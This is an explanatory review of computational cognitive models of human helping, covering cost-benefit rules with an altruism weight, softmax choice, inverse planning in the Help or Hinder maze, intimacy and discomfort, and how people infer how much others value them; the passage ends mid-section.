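# Computational Cognitive Models of Human Helping and Altruistic Weighting

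## What does it mean to model helping as a decision?

A computational model of helping is a small set of equations that predicts whether and how one person (the *helper*) will help another (the *recipient*), given what the recipient needs and how much providing it would burden the helper. Cognitive scientists, economists and neuroscientists all build such models. In most of them, the helper chooses whether to help by weighing the benefit to the recipient against that burden. Bridgers and Gweon (2018) argued for this view in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, a review of research on young children. They treat an act of help as the output of a decision process rather than simply a response to a cue such as another person's distress.

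Suppose a shopper in a large, nearly empty supermarket jumps for a can of tomato paste on the top shelf and misses, while someone taller stands nearby. This is one of a hundred scenarios that Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) presented to American adults in *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*. The taller person has to work out what the shopper wants, which is easy here but often isn't. They also have to decide how much it matters that the shopper gets the can, compared with the inconvenience of walking over, and find an action that would work, such as handing down the can or fetching an employee.

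Any of these can fail on its own, and the failures look alike from the outside. In an experiment that Bridgers and Gweon re-examine, 18-month-olds readily picked up things an adult had dropped, but hardly ever used a rake to get blocks out of a box for an adult who was plainly reaching for them. The children had watched someone use the rake but had never used it themselves. Bridgers and Gweon speculate that the toddlers may have lacked the ability to help rather than the desire. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) simulates the opposite failure, in which agents understand a partner but have no reason to help. Agents that could predict a partner's moves but gave the partner's welfare no weight remained in mutual defection, while agents with the same predictive machinery that did weigh the partner's welfare came to cooperate.

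### The helping rule

Three terms recur in everything that follows. The *reward* of an outcome is what it is worth to a person, the *cost* is what the person gives up to bring it about, and *utility* is the reward minus the cost. To get from there to helping, the models let the recipient's gain enter the helper's own sum, after multiplying it by a number *w*, the *altruism weight*. If *B* is the recipient's gain and *C* the helper's cost, the rule is:

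help if *w* × *B* > *C*

A helper with *w* = 0 ignores the recipient. With *w* = 1, the recipient's gains count as much as the helper's own, and with a negative *w*, the helper would accept a loss to harm the recipient. In *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) define utility as a person's own welfare plus λ times the other person's welfare. Their λ is the same as *w* and is known in evolutionary psychology as the welfare trade-off ratio. They regard social value orientation, an older measure from social psychology, as fundamentally the same thing. In their example, Alice can take $5 for herself, or let Bob have $10 and take nothing. She should prefer the second option only if her weight on Bob is above 0.5, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. A single choice therefore shows only whether her weight is above or below a threshold.

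For a sense of scale, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose repeatedly between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger, and found that most gave the stranger's payoff a positive weight but weighted their own about nine times more. Taken at face value, that is a *w* of roughly one ninth: giving up one unit makes sense only if the stranger gains more than nine. (The conversion is rough, because their fitted equation also has terms for disliking inequality.)

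*C* includes social discomfort as well as money and physical effort. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) divides the cost of an action into physical effort and social discomfort. Its example is someone in a crowded hall who takes the long way to the water station to avoid squeezing past strangers. In the supermarket, the awkwardness of approaching the shopper may well outweigh the effort of stretching.

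A weight also can't be interpreted without knowing the units of *B* and *C*. Qi and colleagues assume that a dollar adds the same welfare to either person, though they acknowledge that this may not hold exactly. If Bob is poor and Alice knows it, $10 may do him more good than it would do her. A researcher who enters his benefit as 10 would then overestimate Alice's *w*.

### Choices with noise in them

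Taken literally, the rule is a switch. With *B* = 10 and *C* = 3, someone whose weight is 0.31 always helps and someone whose weight is 0.29 never does. Nobody behaves like that. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, give one reason: people's estimates of what a plan is worth are inexact, so they sometimes pick the wrong one, and do so more often when the options are close. The usual repair is *softmax choice*, which turns the difference in value into a probability:

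P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*wB* − *C*)))

The bracket *wB* − *C* is the net value of helping, with doing nothing counted as zero. If the gain is still 10 and the cost still 3, a helper with *w* = 0.4 has a net value of 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, and with β = 1 the formula gives a chance of helping of about 0.73. With *w* = 0.2 the net value is −1 and the chance falls to about 0.27, so the second helper still sometimes helps even though, by their own weighting, doing nothing is better.

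The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0, both options are equally likely, whatever their values. At β = 5, the two probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, so people almost always choose the option with the higher value. Some papers divide by a temperature instead of multiplying by β. The model is the same, but a higher temperature means noisier choices.

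Wu and colleagues tested a model of this family on their everyday scenes. In their study 215 people each rated how likely they would be to help in 50 of the scenes, and 140 of the same people later rated scenes for possible motives and costs. The researchers boiled the ratings down to one benefit score and one cost score per scene, then compared seven equations for the utility of helping. The winner was among the simplest:

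*U* = −*w*_cost × Cost + (1 − *w*_cost) × Benefit + *b*

Here *w*_cost is the share of attention that a person gives to cost, and *b* is the person's inclination to help regardless of the scene. Adding curved costs, curved benefits or a bonus for urgency did not improve the model enough to justify the extra parameters. For choices held out of the fitting, the predicted share of people helping in each scene correlated with the actual share at 0.82, which is a good fit over a varied set of situations. But the participants only imagined the scenes, so they gave up nothing by choosing to help.

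### Help that takes several steps

Handing down a can is a single act, but much help is a sequence of actions in which the early steps take time or effort and achieve nothing until later. Modeling this requires a way to represent planning, usually a *Markov decision process*. It describes a small world in five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes delayed rewards count for a little less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Planning means working out, for each action, the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Softmax is then applied to those totals.

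*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used this framework to define helping. In its maze, a character named Small heads for a flower or a tree, and about 40% of its moves fail. A stronger character, Large, can push both boulders and Small. Each move subtracts 1 from Large's reward, and standing still subtracts 0.1. When Large has a social goal, the rest of its reward is a weight times the reward it expects Small to get. Large is a helper if the weight is positive and a hinderer if it is negative.

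Suppose a boulder blocks Small's path and clearing it takes four moves. Large loses 4 units of utility by clearing it and 0.4 by standing still for the same time. Ignoring the discount, Large does better by clearing it if the weight times Small's expected gain exceeds 3.6. This is the same helping rule, applied to a future gain. To estimate that gain, Large has to predict what Small will do once the path is clear, so the helper's planning includes a model of the recipient's planning. The definition also doesn't tie helping to a particular movement. Clearing a boulder, shoving Small onto the flower and stepping out of the way all count as helping if they raise Small's expected utility.

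### Choosing and inferring

Ullman and colleagues built the maze to explain how people watching it decide that Large is helping, not to find out when people help. The same equation serves both purposes, which continues to cause confusion in the literature.

*Bayes' rule*, which describes how to revise a belief on new evidence, links the two uses. It multiplies the prior plausibility of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an onlooker thinks a helper's weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.2, then sees the helper give up 3 so that someone else gains 10. Under softmax, the probability of this act is 0.73 if the weight is 0.4 and 0.27 if it is 0.2. The onlooker's belief in the higher weight therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second identical act would raise it to 0.88. If the helper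 had given up only 0.5, the belief would have risen only to 0.54, because a helper with either weight would very probably have helped (0.97 and 0.82). Researchers use the term *inverse planning* for running the model of choice backwards in this way, to infer the weight from the action.

A model of how a helper chooses and a model of what an onlooker infers from that choice can use all the same symbols and still describe different things. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present their naive utility calculus, the theory that people understand others as maximising reward minus cost, as an account of people's intuitive theory of behaviour, not of behaviour itself. They compare it with intuitive physics, which is too simple but still works well enough for everyday life. Evidence that onlookers reason this way would therefore stand even if no helper had ever weighed a cost, and a close fit to helpers'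 choices does not show how onlookers interpret them.

People's preferences can differ from what others believe those preferences to be. Stanley and colleagues had participants alternate between choosing for themselves and predicting others' choices, and estimated the choosers' preferences separately from the predictors' beliefs. Predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but choosers minded being ahead more.

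### Weights and motives

A researcher who fits *w* to someone's choices is in the onlooker's position and recovers a rate of exchange. Someone who reliably pays 3 to give a stranger 10 has a weight of at least 0.3, whether they feel for the stranger, dread the guilt of refusing or think somebody is watching. Qi and colleagues describe their λ as the sum of several social forces, including norms and reputation as well as direct concern. The name "altruism weight" is therefore a little unfortunate. In the sense discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, altruism means deliberately helping someone for that person's sake, and *w* doesn't show whether anyone helps for that reason.

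Asking people about their motives does not clearly solve this problem. Wu and colleagues had raters score each scene on twelve considerations, including empathy, guilt, reputation and expected return favours. Eleven formed a single factor, and only the cost to the helper was separate. This is probably because, when help would do a stranger a lot of good, refusing also feels worse and helping also looks better. The "benefit" in their winning equation therefore mixes the recipient's benefit with the helper's.

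Sometimes a better task can pull motives apart. van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, started from the trust game, in which an investor sends tokens to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies them, and the trustee decides how many to send back. A trustee who wants an even split and a trustee who wants to avoid the guilt of disappointing the investor will both return half. The team broke the tie by letting the multiplier vary while the investor went on believing it was always four. For an investor who sends all ten tokens, the motives then predict these returns:

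| Actual multiplier | Tokens the trustee holds | Returned to avoid guilt | Returned for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 |

Of 57 trustees, 24 behaved like even-splitters, 5 behaved like guilt-avoiders, who try to meet the investor's expectations, and 7 were greedy. The other 21 followed whichever of the first two principles let them keep more money, splitting evenly when the multiplier was two and meeting the investor's expectations when it was six. In the ordinary game, where the multiplier is fixed at four, those 21 would have looked exactly like the 29 who consistently followed one of the two principles.

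Many motives may be at work. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (2024) studied people who could pay to help the victim of an unfair act or to punish the wrongdoer, and a model with seven motives fitted their choices best. A single weight can still predict well in similar situations, but it becomes less reliable when the situation changes in a way that affects one motive and not another. For example, two people may both show *w* = 0.4 in front of an audience, but only one of them may show the same weight when alone.

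### What people do and what they ought to do

All of these models are *descriptive*, meaning that they aim to capture what people do. People's behaviour is far from their stated standards, and Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025) measured this gap in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*. One player could take a bonus, which left a second player with nothing, or turn it down so that the second player kept their points. On a scale from 0 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), 75 people rated turning it down at 0.82 on average and taking it at 0.26. When 70 other people made the choice for real money, they turned down the bonus 33% of the time.

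People who judged more strictly did not behave much better themselves. Among 72 people who did both tasks, the correlation between a person's ratings and their own conduct was indistinguishable from zero. In a later sample of 358, it was detectable but weak. The same utility equation fitted both tasks, but with different parameters. People leaned towards sparing whoever was worst off when judging, and towards the larger total when acting.

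Lugrin and colleagues distinguish *descriptive norms*, what most people do, from *prescriptive norms*, what a group believes one should do. The human weight on others could refer to either, and both are facts about people. The raters in this experiment earned money for guessing the majority's answer, so the 0.82 reflects a shared opinion, which could be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats how altruistic anyone ought to be as a question for ethics. A model's goodness of fit doesn't directly bear on that question, so finding that people count a stranger at one ninth of themselves doesn't show that they should.

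The models' vocabulary can obscure this. When a modeller writes that softmax favours the "better" option, "better" means better by the helper's own weights, whatever they are. A person with *w* = 0 makes the optimal choice, in the model's terms, by walking past the shopper without helping.

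## How do people recognise that someone is helping?

A passer-by who watches a woman carry her elderly neighbour's shopping up four flights of stairs can't see how much weight she gives to her neighbour's gain, but most people would still say straight away that she is helping. According to the naive utility calculus, they infer this by assuming that she chose the plan with the highest reward minus cost, then asking which rewards and costs would have made that plan worth choosing.

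Each choice limits the possible answers. On this theory, someone who walks past a plate of biscuits and climbs a ladder for crackers must prefer crackers by enough to justify the extra effort. If the crackers had been closer, the same choice would have revealed much less, since even someone who mildly preferred biscuits might have made it. Helping adds another unknown. The trip upstairs suggests that *w* × *B* was greater than *C*, but the passer-by needs some idea of two of these quantities to infer anything about the third.

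Jara-Ettinger and colleagues add that helping is harder for some people than for others, and that people decide whether to help based on how hard they expect it to be, not how hard it turns out to be. A refusal to carry boxes is therefore weaker evidence of indifference if it comes from someone with a bad back. In one of their experiments, even two-year-olds judged a clumsy puppet who refused to help to be nicer than a skilled one who refused. Similarly, a man who agrees to move a friend's sofa because he thinks it is light has shown less concern than one who agrees knowing it is heavy.

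Some actions are also rewarding in themselves, and the woman on the stairs may simply want the exercise. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that observers start by treating actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and look for another explanation only when this one doesn't fit. Without such a rule, the theory would let an observer explain any act of help as something the helper enjoyed doing.

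### Running a helper's plan in reverse

Ullman and colleagues turned this idea into a working model, using the maze in which Small heads for a flower or a tree and Large can push both boulders and Small. When Large has a social goal, its reward at each step is:

*R*(Large) = *ρ* × E[*R*(Small)] − *c*(Large's action)

Here *ρ* is the altruism weight, E[*R*(Small)] is the reward that Large expects Small to get, and *c* is the cost of Large's own move. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) reuses the model to study how viewers experience animations. It includes helpers, hinderers and a neutral character, whose weight is zero.

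The model first calculates the probability of each move Small could make, given each of Small's possible destinations. It then does the same for Large under four possible goals: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping Small and hindering Small. What counts as helping depends on where Small is going, so the model works out the two social goals separately for each destination. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each pairing of a goal for Large with a goal for Small, given what both characters did. Adding up the probabilities of the pairings in which Large is helping gives the probability that Large is helping, even if the observer never learns where Small was going.

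In one scenario, Large wanders over both the flower and the tree, which fits several goals, and then steps into Small's path. Suppose this step is worth 1 unit more than standing still if Large wants to hinder, and 1 unit less under each of the other goals. Ullman and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 2, which makes the probability of the step 0.88 for a hinderer and 0.12 otherwise. If all four goals were equally likely beforehand, the step raises the probability that Large wants to hinder from 0.25 to 0.71. A second such step would raise it to 0.95.

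The observer doesn't know how much Large cares either, so the model averages over a range of weights, from 1 for weak concern to 9 for strong concern. These weights aren't comparable to the one ninth that Stanley and colleagues' participants gave a stranger's money, because *ρ* multiplies a reward whose units the modellers chose.

### What people saw in the maze

Ullman and colleagues showed 24 scenarios to 20 adults. To follow people's judgments as the evidence came in, they cut each scenario off at four points, making 96 clips. After each clip, participants picked one of the four goals for Large and rated their confidence.

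The rival model used ten visual cues and no reasoning about goals. The cues included how far Large had just moved, how close it was to Small and to each object, and whether those distances were shrinking. Ullman and colleagues fitted this model directly to the participants' average answers, which gave it a considerable advantage. They took the inverse-planning model's β and discount factor from earlier work, but chose ranges for its other parameters that suited the clips.

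Overall, the two models came out close, with a correlation with human judgments of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. The breakdown by goal is much more informative:

| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model was slightly better at recognising that Large wanted an object, and both models were equally good at telling social goals from object goals (0.84). The cue model was worse at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation with people's judgments was 0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning. In many clips that people confidently called one or the other, it gave the two about equal probability. This makes sense, because a character that approaches Small and pushes it may be doing either, depending on whether the push leaves Small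 better placed to reach its goal.

The cue model also generalised poorly to new kinds of scenario. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, the correlation was 0.36. Overfitting therefore probably explains some of the model's respectable overall score.

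By the end of the full videos, people and the inverse-planning model favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. They differed more in the early clips. In one, Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up from behind, pushes Small one step and leaves for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because Small was already nearly there and Large could have avoided the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with goals they think very unlikely to succeed, while a helper in their model acts only if there is some chance of a worthwhile reward. Both cases suggest that people treat a friendly gesture as evidence of helping even when it achieves little.

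The model makes several simplifications:

- Both characters know the whole maze, and Large can predict Small's behaviour accurately. Well-meant but mistaken help, such as clearing the way to the tree for someone who wants the flower, therefore never arises.
- Large reasons about Small's plans, but Small treats Large as something that moves at random. Small has no reason to wait for a boulder to be cleared, or to ask.
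- Helping means advancing the goal that the recipient has now. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, give the example of a mother who puts a hat and scarf on a child impatient to go out and play in the snow. Adults can see this as help, but in the maze model it looks more like an obstacle.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also criticise the experiment for giving participants only four answers to choose from, one of which was "help". Participants might not have described the clips as helping unprompted.

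The experiment tested only one set of ten simple cues, so it is also unclear how far the result counts against visual accounts in general. In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) built a neural network that uses visual information about how the characters relate to one another, with no explicit model of the social or physical world. It accurately predicted people's judgments of social interactions in animations and natural videos. A brain-imaging study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, compared this network with an inverse-planning model and found that both helped explain activity in brain regions involved in social perception and in reasoning about minds. People may well use both methods, perhaps forming a quick visual impression first and reasoning more slowly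 about goals when that impression is ambiguous.

### From a helpful act to a relationship

A clip from the maze shows what Large is doing at the moment, but outside the laboratory people also want to know who will help whom in the future. Powell (2022), in *Adopted Utility Calculus*, proposes that humans start life with a concept of social affiliation in which one person is affiliated with another to the extent that they consistently take on the other's goals and needs as their own.

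In the notation used so far, affiliation is a lasting weight that one person has towards one other person, whereas a kind disposition would be a positive weight towards people in general. If the woman on the stairs is kind, an observer should predict that she will probably help a stranger tomorrow, but if she is only fond of her neighbour, she may not. According to *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, 14- and 15-month-olds expect a helper to help the same character again but not a new one, which fits Powell's view.

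Powell argues that this one concept can explain how infants reason about imitation, fairness, similarity and social groups, without an inborn moral sense or a separate psychology of coalitions. The explanation is appealingly simple, but it requires a lot of infants. They must represent one person's utility as part of another's, and compare the recipient's effort with the effort they would have needed alone. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues think adults do this but infants may not. They describe two simpler concepts that could produce the same results in most experiments.

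One account treats helping as *enabling*. The observer understands that the helper wants the recipient to succeed, but registers only the change from failure to success, not how much effort the recipient saved. The other account treats helping as *joint action*. The observer tracks effort, but adds it up across both people and sees them as working towards a shared goal, not as one person serving the other's goal.

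Suppose a lion wants a toy in a box and could open the lid alone with some effort, but a dog opens it instead. The concepts then lead to different readings:

| Concept | The dog's goal | Dog pays 2, lion saves 6 | Dog pays 5, lion saves 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-based | Make it easier for the lion | Helping | Helping, and a sign of strong concern |
| Enabling | Make it possible for the lion | Not helping, as the lion could have managed | Not helping, for the same reason |
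| Joint action | Get the toy together | Efficient teamwork | Wasteful teamwork |

Joint action also has the odd consequence that an observer who sees only a shared goal shouldn't be surprised if the dog takes the toy for itself.

Most infant experiments can't separate these concepts, because the recipient tries and fails before the helper steps in, so the help both makes success possible and reduces the recipient's costs. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the distinction directly. Twelve-month-olds showed no sign of expecting a helper to reduce the recipient's costs, but three-year-olds could identify the character who had reduced them as the helper.

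The enabling concept is too narrow to describe how adults recognise help. Ullman and colleagues' participants recognised help that only made things easier. So did adults in an experiment by He and colleagues (2020), reviewed by Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues. These adults were most likely to see an ambiguous action as helping when it was an inefficient way for the actor to reach an object and made things easier for the other character. Ullman and colleagues' maze experiment is less decisive about joint action because "working together" was not among the possible answers.

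Hindering raises a similar question. A negative weight means spite, a wish to make the other person worse off, but people also get in each other's way because they want the same thing. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested which of these two motives infants see when one person hinders another. Even adults can find it hard to tell them apart. In the one full video where people and the maze model favoured different goals, both gave nearly equal probabilities to Large hindering Small and Large wanting the flower.

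### When the relationship changes the cost

Powell's account makes a relationship a matter of how much one person values another's welfare. Chen, Thomas and colleagues argue in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* that this leaves something out. Two colleagues may be strongly invested in each other's success and still feel awkward drinking from the same cup. The researchers call the missing dimension *intimacy*, and in their model it lowers the discomfort of actions that leave people exposed to each other:

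discomfort = risk × (1 − *I*)^γ

*I* runs from 0 for a completely formal relationship to 1 for a completely intimate one. *Risk* is how much contact or vulnerability the action involves, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy increases. An action's utility is its reward minus physical effort and discomfort, each multiplied by a fitted weight. The model treats the pair as a single planner making a joint choice.

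Suppose two people share a burrito, and an onlooker thinks they are equally likely to be a couple (*I* = 0.9) or near-strangers (*I* = 0.1). They can take turns biting it, which has a risk of 1, or fetch a knife, which takes 2 units of effort. With a discomfort weight of 4 and γ = 1, the discomfort of biting is 0.4 for the couple and 3.6 for the near-strangers. Softmax with β = 1 then gives biting a probability of 0.83 for the couple and 0.17 for the near-strangers, so seeing them bite raises the onlooker's belief that they are a couple from 0.50 to 0.83. If the knife is farther away and takes 4 units of effort to fetch, the belief rises only to 0.62, because even near-strangers might then accept the discomfort.

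Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 American adults, who read short stories about pairs of people and reported their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did. In some experiments participants knew the relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food, and in others they did the reverse. Four of the experiments also asked them to infer how much effort the less intimate option would have taken. The last two replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag or lending an unlocked phone. A language model listed the alternatives each pair might have considered and rated their risk and effort, so the researchers didn't have to specify these by hand.

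People's inferences changed with the relationship as the model predicts. They took sharing as stronger evidence of hunger when it was between formal acquaintances, who had to overcome more discomfort, and took declining to share as stronger evidence of *not* being hungry when it was between intimates. Averaged over scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's changes in belief at about 0.99 for both food and non-food stories. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the correlation for the non-food stories was 0.98.

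Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced ones. A "vanilla" version, with reward and effort but no discomfort, produced nearly the same output whatever the relationship. A "discomfort-only" version treated biting from the same burrito as evidence of intimacy, but could not account for this evidence being weaker when the pair are starving or the knives are far away.

The full model's advantage is smaller in some places than the correlations suggest. The vanilla model has no relationship variable, so it was bound to fail when participants had to infer a relationship. Inferences about desire are a fairer test, and the full model predicted individual answers to those questions only slightly better. The researchers also adjusted the published version after looking at the errors, giving more weight to relevant alternatives when an action is surprising. The preregistered version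 of the full model did not reliably beat the vanilla model in two of the three experiments about desire. The averages show a clear effect of relationships, but the evidence for this particular equation is weaker.

These stories are about sharing, but the same discomfort should affect how people interpret help. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.4 to both a friend's benefit and a stranger's, and each needs sunscreen rubbed on their back. The benefit is 10, so helping either is worth 4 to the helper. The effort subtracts 1 from this, and the discomfort of touching the stranger subtracts another 4. The helper will probably help the friend but not the stranger. An onlooker who overlooks the discomfort would conclude that the helper's weight on the stranger is probably below 0.1, when it is 0.4, the same as for the friend.

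In *Cognitive representations of social relationships and their developmental origins*, Thomas (2026) suggests that people also represent a relationship's strength, meaning how strongly it obliges the people in it to act in certain ways and how likely they are to continue it. An onlooker might then expect a woman to visit her sick brother because she is his sister, whatever she feels about him.

It is still unclear whether intimacy is separate from concern for another's welfare. People report being more comfortable sharing a cup with someone they value. This could be because the value of the relationship outweighs the risk of infection, or because people tend to be intimate with those they value and intimacy itself removes the discomfort. Chen and colleagues describe both explanations, but neither of their reduced models includes a weight on the other person's welfare, so the six experiments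 do not distinguish between these explanations. A better test would vary intimacy and concern independently, for example by comparing two devoted but formal colleagues with a couple who no longer care much about each other.

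## How do people work out how much someone else values them?

You would probably be angrier if a woman grabbed your scarf to wipe tomato juice off her face than if she used it as a tourniquet for her bleeding child, although the scarf is stained either way. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) use this example in *Rational inferences about social valuation* to argue that people react both to the harm an action does them and to what it reveals about how much the other person values them.

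People try to estimate the other person's welfare trade-off ratio towards them, or *w*. This estimate is useful because *w* carries over to new situations. A friend who was too ill to help you move house last month may still value you highly, but a running tally of favours would not show this.

### From choices to a weight

Under the helping rule, a partner who gives up 3 so that you get 10 has a *w* above 0.3. If the same partner then refuses to give up 6 for the same gain, *w* is below 0.6. Learning that the partner would give up 1 for you to get 10 adds nothing, because it only shows that *w* is above 0.1, which you already knew.

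To allow for inconsistent choices, Quillien and colleagues assume that people misjudge the ratio of cost to benefit slightly each time, which serves the same purpose as softmax. The typical error, estimated from how people play such games, is about 0.16. With that error, a partner with a weight of 0.5 has an 89% chance of giving up 3 so that you gain 10, and a partner with a weight of 0.1 still has an 11% chance.

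With noise, the two limits become a probability distribution. The table starts with five equally likely weights and applies Bayes' rule after each choice:

| Partner's weight | At the start | After giving up 3 | After also refusing to give up 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

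Weights between 0.3 and 0.6 are now the most likely, but 0.7 is still quite possible. To predict the partner's next choice, you work out how likely a person with each weight is to give, then average these chances using the last column. This partner has about a 50% chance of giving up 4.5 so that you get 10, and about an 85% chance of giving up 2.

### Do people's predictions match?

Quillien and colleagues compared people with a *Bayesian ideal observer*, a model that makes these calculations exactly. Participants saw an imaginary acquaintance make two choices between money for themselves and money for the participant, then predicted five more. Each participant did this for ten acquaintances. The team recruited 200 Americans and, after excluding those who failed the checks, analysed data from 63 in the first study and 67 in the second.

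Average predictions correlated with the model's at 0.98 in the first study and 0.99 in the second. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any model in which people give less when giving costs more would do fairly well. The design includes a stricter test. All five generous partners gave up the same total and delivered the same total (apart from a $2 slip in the materials), and the five selfish partners were matched in the same way. Four of the ten show how much the implied weights still differed:

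| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Model's estimate of *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives up $29 so you get $29 | Gives you $96 and avoids losing $15 | 1.53 |
| E | Gives up $5 so you get $35 | Gives up $9 so you get $90 | 1.04 |
| F | Takes $50 when you could have had $29 | Takes $10 when you could have had $6 | 0.36 |
| J | Takes $1 when you could have had $35 | Takes $59 when you could have had nothing | −0.49 |

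Participants expected more from A than from E, and more from F than from J. Adding up the money can't explain either difference. They were also angrier at partners like J than at partners like F, although both cost them $35. Gratitude toward the generous partners hardly varied, possibly because most ratings were near the top of the scale.

Much of each estimate comes from what the observer believed beforehand. E's choices show only that *w* is above about 0.14, but the model estimates 1.04 because its prior was centred on 0.55 and very wide. Quillien and colleagues took this prior from participants' predictions about acquaintances they had not yet seen choose. They had originally planned to base it on how people really play the game, but participants' expectations fitted better. Using those expectations makes sense for a model of what people believe, though it also means people could reason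 well from the evidence and still be wrong about their acquaintances.

### When a bigger gift shows a smaller weight

If people judge others by *w*, they should sometimes prefer a partner who gives them less. Someone who shares 20% of 50 cents gives you 10 cents, while someone who shares half of 10 cents gives you 5. *Rational information search in welfare-tradeoff cognition* (Quillien, 2023) reviews experiments in which people tended to prefer the second partner, often even when this lost them money.

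In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues extended this work by hiding how much the giver had. In their game, an acquaintance wins either $20 or $100 in a raffle and shares some of it. The 129 participants from Britain and the United States rated how much the acquaintance cared about them. When they didn't know how much the acquaintance had won, they gave lower ratings for a gift of $25 than for a gift of $20.

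A $25 gift must have come from a rich giver who had $100 and kept three quarters of it, because a poor giver had only $20. A $20 gift could be a fifth of a rich giver's money or all of a poor giver's. In the model, each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, to both giver and recipient. With the fitted values, the best choice for someone with $100 is to give $25 if their weight, *w*, is about 0.66, and $20 if it is about 0.61. Giving away all of $20 is best only if *w* is at least 2.4. Even a modest chance that the giver was poor can therefore make the $20 gift look more caring than the $25 gift.

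The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96, and models in which perceived concern simply rises with the size of the gift fitted much worse. However, participants adjusted too little for the odds. They reasoned as if about 41% of the balls were worth $100 when the true figure was 20%, and as if about 61% were when it was 80%.

Horner and colleagues point out that the effect depends on having only two possible amounts. If wealth varied smoothly, an extra $5 would reveal little about it, and the larger gift would probably look kinder. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people consider what the giver could afford, but not that generous people usually look worse when they give more.

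### Which choices are worth watching?

Some choices reveal very little about how much a person values you. If a partner can either take $20 or let you have $1, almost anyone would take the $20. If the alternative is $30 for you, either decision would be informative. Quillien measures the value of seeing a choice by how far each possible decision would shift the observer's beliefs, on average, weighted by the probability of each decision. For the partner in the first table, seeing whether they would give up 4.5 for you to get 10 provides about 0.32 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Seeing whether they would give up 20 provides almost no information, because they would almost certainly refuse.

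Quillien showed adults one choice by a partner and then asked which of two further choices they would most like to see. Their average picks correlated with the model's at 0.88 among 145 students and 0.84 among 193 people recruited online. Participants might have been curious about whatever was hardest to predict, so the second study included pairs in which a computer's coin flip decided one outcome. A coin flip is as unpredictable as possible but reveals nothing about the partner. People preferred to see the partner's decision 57% of the time overall, and about 70% of the time when it was especially informative.

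*Children seek out observations that can reveal a partner’s generosity* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Quillien and Ruggeri, 2026) adapted the task for 97 German-speaking children aged 6 to 12. A puppet called Kiki had made a series of decisions between keeping some stars and giving some to the child, who could later swap them for a small prize. The child then chose which of two decisions to uncover. In one pair, the first decision was between keeping 11 stars and giving the child 6, and the second was between keeping 1 and giving the child 6.

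The children tended to pick the more informative card, including in the eight pairs where both cards offered them the same number of stars. When the numbers differed, they also favored the card that could give them more. The model fit the children's choices much less closely than the adults', with a correlation of 0.49 across the eight equal-star pairs, and age made no detectable difference. The children made little use of what they had already seen Kiki do. They may have forgotten it, since they had no reminder on the screen as the adults did.

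The evidence that children follow this particular model is weak. On a standard measure that penalises models for extra parameters, a model of random choice fitted best. A second analysis, without fitted parameters, favoured the information-seeking models. The children probably had some sense of which decisions were revealing, but the study doesn't establish how they worked it out.

### Concern shown in choices people make for themselves

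Most everyday evidence of concern is less direct than a gift. For example, someone on a crowded bus may move their bag off the next seat before anyone asks. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied cases like this with a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, from which one person takes two treats and leaves the rest for a colleague. The choice reveals different things depending on what the chooser knows about the colleague.

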